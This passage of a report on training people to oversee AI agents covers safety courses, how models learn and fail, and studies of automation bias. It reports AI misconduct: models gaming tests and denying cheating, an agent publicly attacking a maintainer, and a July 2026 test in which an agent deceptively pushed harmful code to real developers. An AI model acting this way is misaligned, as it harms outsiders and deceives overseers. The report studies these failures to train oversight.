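Adults who want to work on AI safety can choose from several courses. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time machine learning bootcamp in London ("alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time programme for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a bootcamp. Student groups run reading courses, such as MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The Center for AI Safety offers a course based on a textbook that covers safety engineering and complex systems as well as machine learning.

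| Course | Time | Who can take it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact: The Future of AI | 2 hours, self-paced | Anyone | What AI can do and where it is heading |
| BlueDot Impact: AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Applicants from any background | Risks of advanced AI, incentives and possible responses |
| BlueDot Impact: Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Applicants who know roughly how language models are trained | Safety techniques and open problems |
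| BlueDot Impact: Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | Applicants with coding experience | A research or engineering project with a mentor |
| MIT AI Alignment: AI Safety Fundamentals | 8 weekly meetings | Beginners | Evidence of misalignment, safety techniques and policy |
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | Skilled professionals and students | Technical safety research |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time | Applicants who pass a coding test and an interview | Machine learning engineering for safety work |

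These courses often, but not always, assume prior skill. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has no set entry requirements, and recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) For BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a two-hour introductory course provides enough background. The MIT group sets no work between meetings. ARENA requires much more background, and even its optional first week is a review of neural networks.

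The technical courses deal with some matters that the school frameworks neglect. BlueDot Impact lists these topics for its technical course in 2026:

- *alignment and RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a model;
- *evaluations and red-teaming*, which means testing a model's abilities and deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
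- *AI control*, or ways of preventing harm even if a model is working against its users;
- *scalable oversight*, or ways for people to supervise AI work that is too difficult or too plentiful to check directly.

AI control is relevant to setting limits for agents and stopping them (competences 3 and 7), and evaluations are relevant to measuring how often a system fails (competences 8 and 10). Scalable oversight addresses the problem faced by the developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language. Some curricula therefore already teach the supervision of agents.

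However, participants mostly study these subjects as research problems. Each week or day of the course consists of two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour online discussion with about eight other people. Someone could finish it with a good understanding of why red-teaming is hard but without ever having tested a system. BlueDot Impact offers practical work in a follow-on course, *Technical AI Safety Project*, which gives priority to graduates of the technical course. A programmer new to AI who took the two-hour introduction, the recommended strategy course, the technical course and the project would spend 87 hours. These courses are a plausible start for a technical guardian, but they would be a poor use of a housing officer's time.

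The course descriptions don't mention tracing who is responsible for a public decision, checking a file against its attachments, or reporting a fault at work. People who want to research AI safety may never need to do these things.

### How many people the courses reach, and with what results

BlueDot Impact, a small organisation, has trained about 12,000 people since 2022. A school framework adopted by one medium-sized country could reach hundreds of times as many. ARENA is much smaller than BlueDot. Its fifth to eighth rounds each had between 26 and 29 in-person participants, and the eighth ended in June 2026.

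The published results are mainly about careers and satisfaction. BlueDot Impact has claimed on its website that 25 percent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. This figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as impactful and isn't compared with outcomes for similar people who didn't take a course. It also seems inconsistent with the organisation's statement that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people trained now work on making AI go well, since 25 percent of 10,000 would be 2,500. The two claims may use different definitions or come from different years, but neither should go into a business case for training overseers.

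ARENA judges itself on how well it attracts good participants, teaches them machine learning skills, introduces them to people in the field and speeds up their move into it. In the last four rounds, participants' average enjoyment ratings ranged from 8.8 to 9.7 out of 10. ARENA also reports that former participants have become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which test advanced AI systems. These jobs are better evidence than the ratings, since employers presumably checked the applicants' skills. But ARENA selects capable people, so some of them would probably have got such jobs without it.

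### The people in between

The school frameworks are for all citizens, and the technical safety courses could help train technical guardians. Assigned overseers, such as the housing officer, get little from either. The officer left school before the AI Literacy Framework existed and has no plans to change careers. The officer could take AGI Strategy, but that course is about steering the development of advanced AI, and the officer has to deal with problems like a page missing from a file.

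Xie and Cullen observed that few initiatives explicitly teach oversight, and the curricula above largely support this. The university governance course discussed earlier comes closer than most, but it is a design for a degree course, which few working adults could take.

Employers in the European Union will have to deal with this gap themselves, since the revised Article 4 leaves them to choose suitable measures for their staff. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, describes the AI Literacy Framework and the EU's general framework for digital skills as a strong foundation, but argues that workplaces also need a method for connecting AI literacy to how staff use AI, what they are responsible for and what could happen if they make a mistake.

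The five questions about the overseer's job are one such method. The council could borrow the restaurant exercise from the AI Literacy Framework and replace the restaurants with old housing files, including some with a page the agent missed. The council would have to write its own instructions for pausing the agent and reporting a fault, because these depend on its software and chain of command.

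## Teaching how AI systems work and go wrong

The technical part of a course mainly supports competence 2, the ability to describe what a system does, what goes into it and how it tends to fail. A housing officer can learn this without programming. Developers usually build an agent like the council's in three steps: they train a model to predict text, train it further to give the answers people want, and connect it to tools. Each step explains some of the faults the officer will meet.

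### Learning from data

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, first learns to predict text. It receives a passage and gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability. Training software then adjusts the model to make the token that came next in the passage more likely. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.05 gives about 3.

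The loss measures how well the model predicts its training text, whether or not the text is true. The model usually gets common facts right, such as the capital of France, because most of what people write about them is correct. Many confident false answers occur when the model has seen little about a subject. It may have seen almost nothing about a small charity's hardship fund, for example, but it can still produce a plausible answer with an income limit and a deadline.

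Bias can enter in the same way. If most of the nurses in the training text are women, the model will predict "she" after "the nurse said". This association makes its text predictions more accurate, but it can do harm when the model summarises a care assessment or ranks job applicants.

Reading the training data doesn't reveal everything a model will learn from it. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes a 2025 experiment by Truthful AI, a research group, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers made one model favour owls and had it generate training data, such as number sequences, that never mentioned them. A second model trained on this data named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, though only between similar models. So a supplier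 who has found nothing objectionable in the training data has not shown that the model is safe.

### Rewarding some answers over others

A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant, and might answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. For some tasks, a program scores the answers instead, for example by running tests on code the model wrote.

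Training a model with rewards from a grader can go wrong because the rewards depend on what the grader can see. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a doctor's letter. One includes a note that the second page was unreadable, while the other leaves this out and reads smoothly. A grader who sees only the summaries may well prefer the smooth one. If this happens often enough, training will make such omissions more common, even though nobody wanted them.

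Flattery has a similar origin, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Reward-seeking*, also called reward hacking, does too. A model that does this pursues a high score instead of the goal the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding model might change the test so that its faulty program passes.

### Giving the model tools

On its own, a model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a program that runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as "open attachment 3". The program opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops the loop. If the program has access to an email account, it can send the model's text to a tenant.

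Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

The agent also depends on what its tools return. If the council's software passed on only page one of the letter, the model could not read page two, however capable it was. On long tasks, the program may replace the record of earlier work with a summary, and a mistake in that summary can mislead the agent for the rest of the job. A stranger can also hide instructions in an attached document, and the agent may follow them.

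### A catalogue of threats

These steps explain most of the threats that a learner should recognise.

| Threat | Mechanism | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Confident false answer | The model produces likely text even where it has little information | A precise detail or reference that nobody can trace |
| Biased decision | The model applies patterns from its data to people they don't fit | Similar people get different results, which rarely shows in a single file |
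| Persuasion and impersonation | A model can tailor its arguments to one person and write as anybody | Pressure to pay or approve, or unknown accounts that vouch for each other |
| Misreported or omitted obstacle | A report that looks complete may earn more reward than an honest one | A finished report with no trace of a necessary step |
| Reward-seeking | The score is an imperfect measure of the goal | The target is met but the job isn't done |
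| Harmful action by an agent | The agent keeps trying new routes to its goal, and its tools reach other people | Contacts or changes that the task did not need |
| Different behaviour in tests | The model picks up clues that it is in a test | Remarks about testing in its reasoning, or worse conduct in use than in tests |

*Confident false answers* are hard to spot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models can present made-up content with the same fluency, citations and assertive phrasing as facts, so users mistake polished writing for reliable information. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. Spotting the problem required knowledge of the subject. Chris Rudge, an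 academic, had noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book that he had never heard of and that seemed to be outside her field.

Detecting *biased decisions* usually requires a comparison. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took the care records of 617 people, swapped the gender in each, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men than for women with identical needs. A council that used such summaries to allocate care might give women less help.

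In an experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot tried to persuade people to give money without naming a specific cause. About 32 percent of those who had received no special training agreed to pay, though they knew that no real money would change hands.

*Misreporting* and *reward-seeking* often go together. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The security company Gray Swan found that reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). An overseer therefore needs figures for the model in use, since an average across models would be almost meaningless.

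*Harmful actions* can target a particular person. Anthropic (2026) describes how an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

*Different behaviour in tests* undermines other evidence about safety. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute examined whether models would sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. Later that year, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

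### The July 2026 test incident

An incident at AISI involved several of these threats. In July 2026, its staff were measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of the 19 actions.

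In the most serious run, the agent failed to solve the task the intended way. It then wrongly concluded that a public software project was part of the exercise and tried to get harmful code accepted into it. Four kinds of observer could have noticed something wrong, and each could see different things.

The project's maintainer saw what looked like an ordinary bug fix from an unfamiliar account. A second account, apparently an independent reviewer, vouched for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the AI agent denied it, then publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while swapping in a new harmful version. The maintainer rejected the change. None of these signs proves bad intent, because newcomers do offer fixes and honest people do make mistakes, but together they were a good reason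 to reject it.

Members of the public could see the same discussion. One of them was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

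Someone reading the agent's reasoning would have seen it judge at one point that the website was more likely "genuinely real", as iTnews reports, but still treat the developers as part of the exercise. It often gave poor reasons for this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools.

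AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. It attributed the misbehavior partly to the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, and faulty instructions that made the task look impossible in some runs. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, either, because AISI had not thought it necessary. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

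In the October investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. They took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the harmful code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet, or asked it about the situation.

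After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

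In Anthropic's own replays, the timing of the warning made a large difference. A warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of runs in which Mythos 5 attacked from 83 to 13 percent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if it received explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum," meaning that the agent's own progress notes made the plan look already approved. This may also explain why AISI's additions, which came when the plan was well advanced, had so little effect.

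The most useful finding for overseers is that a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. If a head of service asks the housing agent whether it always reads every page, a sensible yes tells them very little. The log of the pages it opened is much better evidence.

The agent's written reasoning is worth reading but can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, an automated monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. In the replays, many attacks involved no explicit thought about harm. Such thoughts appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

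All this evidence comes from cybersecurity tests with the usual filters off, so it cannot show how often a housing agent would behave like this. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios, and other models made similar unsanctioned attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

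A teacher could show learners the messages the maintainer saw, one at a time, and ask when they would refuse the code. The exercise should include some clumsy but honest newcomers, so that it also tests for false alarms.

### Does knowing how a model works protect people?

The best direct evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' test of LLMimic, a tutorial in which learners play a language model in training. They first pick the next word from a list with probabilities, and some examples involve gender stereotypes. They then imitate model answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers, and a reward model scores the choice. A wrong choice raises the learner's loss or lowers the reward, and a short explanation follows each question. The tutorial takes about 15 minutes and needs no technical background.

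Fan and colleagues recruited 313 American adults online in December 2025 and analysed the results of 274. They randomly assigned people to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another asked for money without a specific cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting a featured one. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the person agreed to pay or picked the featured hotel.

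The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower in the LLMimic group, which means a smaller percentage drop in probability. If the average effect applied to the chatbot with no specific cause, the share of people who agreed to pay would fall from about 32 to about 22 percent, so the tutorial would keep roughly one person in ten from being persuaded. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 65 percent for the reduction in odds.

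It is less clear why the tutorial worked. LLMimic raised people's self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but people with higher scores were no better at resisting persuasion. A statistical test also found no sign that literacy or trust in AI explained the tutorial's effect. A course evaluated with such a questionnaire could easily raise scores without improving anyone's behaviour.

The tutorial had mixed effects on responses to honest and dishonest requests. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial seems to build resistance to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. For an overseer, this resembles a higher hit rate with more false alarms. More encouragingly, among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to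 the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). They also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. These comparisons involve smaller groups, and the payments were hypothetical.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect right after the tutorial and call for longer studies. A video on AI history is also a weak comparison because it differs from LLMimic in both content and format. The result supports giving all citizens a short lesson like this, at least until someone tests a better one. However, the experiment did not ask participants to find errors in AI work.

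### Learning by auditing

Young people can also learn how a system fails by testing it themselves. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (2024), Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues ran a two-week workshop in which thirteen 14- and 15-year-olds built small machine learning applications and audited each other's. In interviews afterwards, all 13 could identify biases and suggest what in the data or design had caused them.

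In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), the same group then had fourteen teenagers audit a commercial system, the generative model in TikTok's Effect House, a tool for making video filters. The teenagers chose what to test, collected outputs, counted changes in apparent race, gender and age, and presented their results. The researchers did their own audit as a check and reached similar conclusions, though their counts differed slightly. The teenagers also looked into age bias, which professional audits seldom cover.

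These small case studies had no comparison groups, and the teenagers had expert help for two weeks. The studies show that beginners can carry out a sound audit with support, but not that a school course would produce auditors. Auditing still fills two of the gaps in the AI Literacy Framework, because pupils build test cases (competence 10) and look for patterns across many outputs (competence 8). Both skills apply to any system that lets pupils vary the input. A class could do a simple audit with 20 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

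Training people to spot visible flaws has a more uncertain future. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face recognition skills identified 31 percent of the fake faces without training, and a separate group identified 51 percent with it. For people with exceptional face recognition skills, the figures were 41 percent without training and 64 percent with it.

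This is a large gain for five minutes' work, but trained people with ordinary skills still missed about half the fakes. The fakes came from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021, and newer generators may not make the same mistakes. Someone who has learned to count teeth could even become more confident that a fake with perfect teeth is real. When a supposed colleague asks for an urgent payment on a video call, calling back on a known number is safer than studying the face.

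### How much each group needs

*All citizens* need the three steps explained in plain words, without the mathematics of loss. They should be able to recognise false answers, bias, persuasion and impersonation, and know that an AI agent can take actions as well as write. The curriculum overview from MIT RAISE, a university programme for AI education, suggests that schools can teach much of this. Its students learn about datasets, prediction, bias and optimisation through practical work, and consider whom a system affects. A tutorial like LLMimic and a small audit would be a reasonable core for this teaching.

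*Assigned overseers* need to learn about all seven threats, with examples from their own system. The housing officer should know what the agent's tools return, what its summaries may leave out and where the log records each step. The head of service should also be able to ask the supplier how the agent behaves when it can't finish a task, and whether anyone has tested that behaviour on real files.

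*Technical guardians* need the mathematics, practice in reading long agent records, and enough statistics to compare groups. They should be able to write tests that a model can't easily tell from ordinary work, and to check its stated reasons against what it did. They also need to know the limits of a model's written reasoning. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI considers such reasoning insufficient for finding out exactly what drove a model's actions, which would take further experiments and information about training.

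### Principles that outlast the current models

The principles below depend on how developers build these systems, so they should outlast any list of current models' weaknesses:

- Fluent writing is not evidence that the content is true.
- A model learns to satisfy whatever gives the reward, including its blind spots.
- An agent can do anything its tools and permissions allow, whether or not anyone intended it.
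- What a model did is better evidence than what it says it would do.
- Good behaviour in a test counts for less if the model could tell it was a test.

A teacher can pair each principle with a recent case and replace the case every year. The housing officer might study the July incident in 2026 and a different case in 2028, but would still learn to check the log. To test whether learners understand the principle or have only memorised the case, the teacher can give them a system they have never seen and ask where they expect it to fail.

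## Training people to find errors in AI work

People who know how AI systems fail can still approve faulty work. Researchers have studied this with *planted errors*, which are faults they add to the material to see who finds them. Subject knowledge and first-hand experience of failures seem to help more than warnings or familiarity with AI tools, though nobody has compared all four in one study.

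### Three trials with doctors in Pakistan

A team led by researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran three randomised trials in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Every doctor had already taken a course on using AI, so the groups differed only in the help they received during the test.

| Trial | Doctors | What the researchers compared | Difference in score (95% interval) |
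|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 58 | A language model plus ordinary resources, against ordinary resources alone | +27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Planted errors | 44 | AI advice with errors in three of six cases, against advice with no planted errors | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Warning display | 72 | Faulty advice with a warning display, against the same advice without one | +7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) |

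The score is a percentage for each case. It covers the diagnoses a doctor proposes, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with or without a large language model, of whom 58 finished. Average scores were 71.4 percent with the model and 42.6 percent without it, and both groups took about the same time per case. According to LUMS, the doctors' 20 hours of training included how to recognise AI errors.

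The Lahore trial shows that trained doctors did far better with a model than without one, but not how much of the gain came from the course, because both groups had taken it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found a difference of only 2 points (−4 to 8) between doctors with and without a model, in an American trial with 50 doctors and no such course. The training may explain why the gain was larger in Lahore, but the doctors in the two countries may also have differed in many other ways.

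The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors evidently failed to get or accept some good advice. They still beat the model in 31 percent of cases. Ihsan Qazi, who led the research, said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor with perfect judgement would therefore have accepted more of the advice in most cases and less in the rest.

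All 44 doctors in the next trial, which ran from June to August 2025, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including the critical evaluation of AI output. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified advice on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes these errors as subtle but serious ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

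*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those offered faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. That figure is an average over six cases, only three of which came with faulty advice. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on them. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The loss was therefore probably larger still among those who read the faulty advice.

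This result shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because the trial had no untrained group. The trained doctors lost 14 points from the errors. If untrained doctors would have lost 25, the training prevented 11 points of harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 10, it made things worse.

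To tell them apart, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with either sound or faulty advice. They could then compare how much the faulty advice lowered scores with and without training. This would be expensive, because measuring the difference between two drops as precisely as this trial measured one would take about four times as many doctors, roughly 180.

The doctors who received faulty AI advice in half their cases still scored far higher than the doctors in the access trial who worked without a model. The comparison is rough, since these were separate trials with different participants, but a course that taught doctors to ignore AI could easily do more harm than good.

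In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the harm by adding a warning display. All 72 doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The rating averaged ratings from three AI models of different families.

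The display raised scores by 7.6 points, but the interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested the two parts of the display together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The warning also depends on the models that produce it, and if all three shared ChatGPT's mistake, a reassuring colour could make doctors less careful. Still, the trial suggests that trained people can use a specific warning when they are making a decision, and that employers should consider changing the interface as well as training staff.

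Medical students show a related weakness. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot improved the answers of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. All the students received the lecture, so this study can't measure its value either. Teachers can still use the technique of having learners write down their own answer first, which lets the teacher see how the AI changed it.

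### Programmers who missed silent errors

Unlike a diagnosis, which leaves room for disagreement, a program either meets its requirements or doesn't. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent error that passed the supplied checks, and one with an error that made the checks fail. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

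Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent for a program that merged overlapping bookings to 75 percent for one that handled refunds. For 34 of the 43 errors they failed to resolve (79 percent), participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent errors. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably more thorough or more successful than people who rarely did. An employer who picks overseers because they are keen users of AI may therefore not get better ones.

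Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. In the second round they correctly recognised 54 percent of the silent errors, up from 31 percent in the first, and resolved 51 percent, up from 28 percent. Their checks improved, but they did not check more often, as over 90 percent had done some extra checking in both rounds.

This is encouraging for training people with feedback, but every participant got the feedback, so it may not have caused all of the improvement. Participants had also had more practice, and some had learned what kind of experiment they were in. One said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Such suspicion would help in the second round, but it might also lead people to reject good work. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false-alarm rate that could show whether it did.

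Feedback barely changed participants' confidence. Their average confidence rating on tasks with silent errors was 4.17 before they saw their results and 4.09 afterwards. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 people who caught one silent error and missed another, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the error they caught. An officer who feels less thorough than usual therefore has a good reason to check again, though a supervisor would learn little from an officer's claim to have been very thorough.

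A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came straight after one with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### Expertise can also make people reject good advice

If subject knowledge helps people find errors, experts should be the best overseers, but they may also be too ready to trust their own judgment over the AI's. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants recruited online. Both groups received a short lesson on praising students effectively, then judged whether tutors' comments met the standard. The researchers set the AI's advice to be right 80 percent of the time.

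The table compares judgements made without AI with judgements made after seeing only the AI's verdict.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay participants, no AI | Lay participants, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

The AI misled both groups, but tutors less than lay participants. Tutors also rejected more of its correct advice, and overall they gained almost nothing from using the AI. Across all conditions, including some in which the AI explained its verdict, tutors were right 71 percent of the time and lay participants 75 percent. Both groups would have been right more often if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

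That doesn't make lay participants better overseers in general. Deferring to an AI works well when it is right four times out of five. According to the table, tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts, but for each one they avoided, they rejected about three more correct ones. Their approach is better if missing an error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. A council might well decide that it does when a missed error puts a person with lung disease in the wrong flat and a false alarm takes up ten minutes of an officer's time.

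The groups also differed in age. Without AI, the tutors did no better than lay participants, so they may not have been experts at this task. Their readiness to override the AI may have come from confidence rather than skill. A course that builds confidence without improving judgement could also make people readier to override AI.

### Meeting failures during training

Long before language models, psychologists in Berlin studied a similar problem by having engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening gauges and graphs, but they also had other tasks to do.

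In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people about a diagnostic aid's failures with also letting them experience some. They told all 24 students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During practice, half of the students also encountered two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. When the aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault in the test, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the aid gave no alarm again three faults later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, presumably because by then everyone had experienced a failure.

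The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students had trained with false diagnoses instead of missing alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not watch the gauges more closely when the aid reported no fault. People evidently learn which part of a system to distrust, so a course has to include failures of every important function.

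The effect can last for at least a couple of hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, showed half of 88 students a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of a session. When the aid gave another at the end, two of these students (4.5 percent) accepted it, compared with nine of the rest (20.4 percent). It made no clear difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final failure. The numbers are small, but the direction agrees with the other Berlin results.

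The programmers' extra alertness seems to have faded much faster. One possible reason is that the Berlin students met the same kind of failure twice, while the programmers went from an error the checks had caught to one they had missed. People who see a check fail learn to act on failed checks, but they learn little about what to do when every check passes. The programming result may also be due to chance, because it is based on so few people.

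In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin experiments support a weaker claim, that training with failures makes some errors less common but does not eliminate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held to account. An effect measured on a simulated spacecraft might therefore be much larger or smaller in a housing office.

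### A drill for checking AI work

These findings suggest a drill with five steps:

1. State what would prove the output wrong.
2. Look for that evidence.
3. Decide whether to accept the output, correct it or get help.
4. Record how confident you are.
5. Get feedback.

Nobody has tested this drill as a whole. The case for it rests mostly on a finding by Dissanayake and colleagues, who traced what the programmers did before each of the 43 silent errors got through and found that most of the failures happened early.

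| What the programmer did | Errors missed or left unfixed | What the drill asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | Look for more evidence |
| Did general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 | Name a specific way the output could be wrong |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Go through all the requirements |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 | Write down the expected result first |
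| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 | Get help before approving |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the programmer never tested a risk specific to the task, so the drill starts with a statement of what would prove the output wrong. Telling people to "check carefully" would probably have produced more general checks.

The refund error from the experiment makes a good exercise, and it works without any programming. Suppose a sports centre uses an AI agent to work out what each member owes. The rules are to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. One member has these records:

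| Date | Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Class pass | £40 | Approved charge |
| 5 March | Class pass | £40 | Refund |
| 9 March | Towel hire | £5 | Approved charge |
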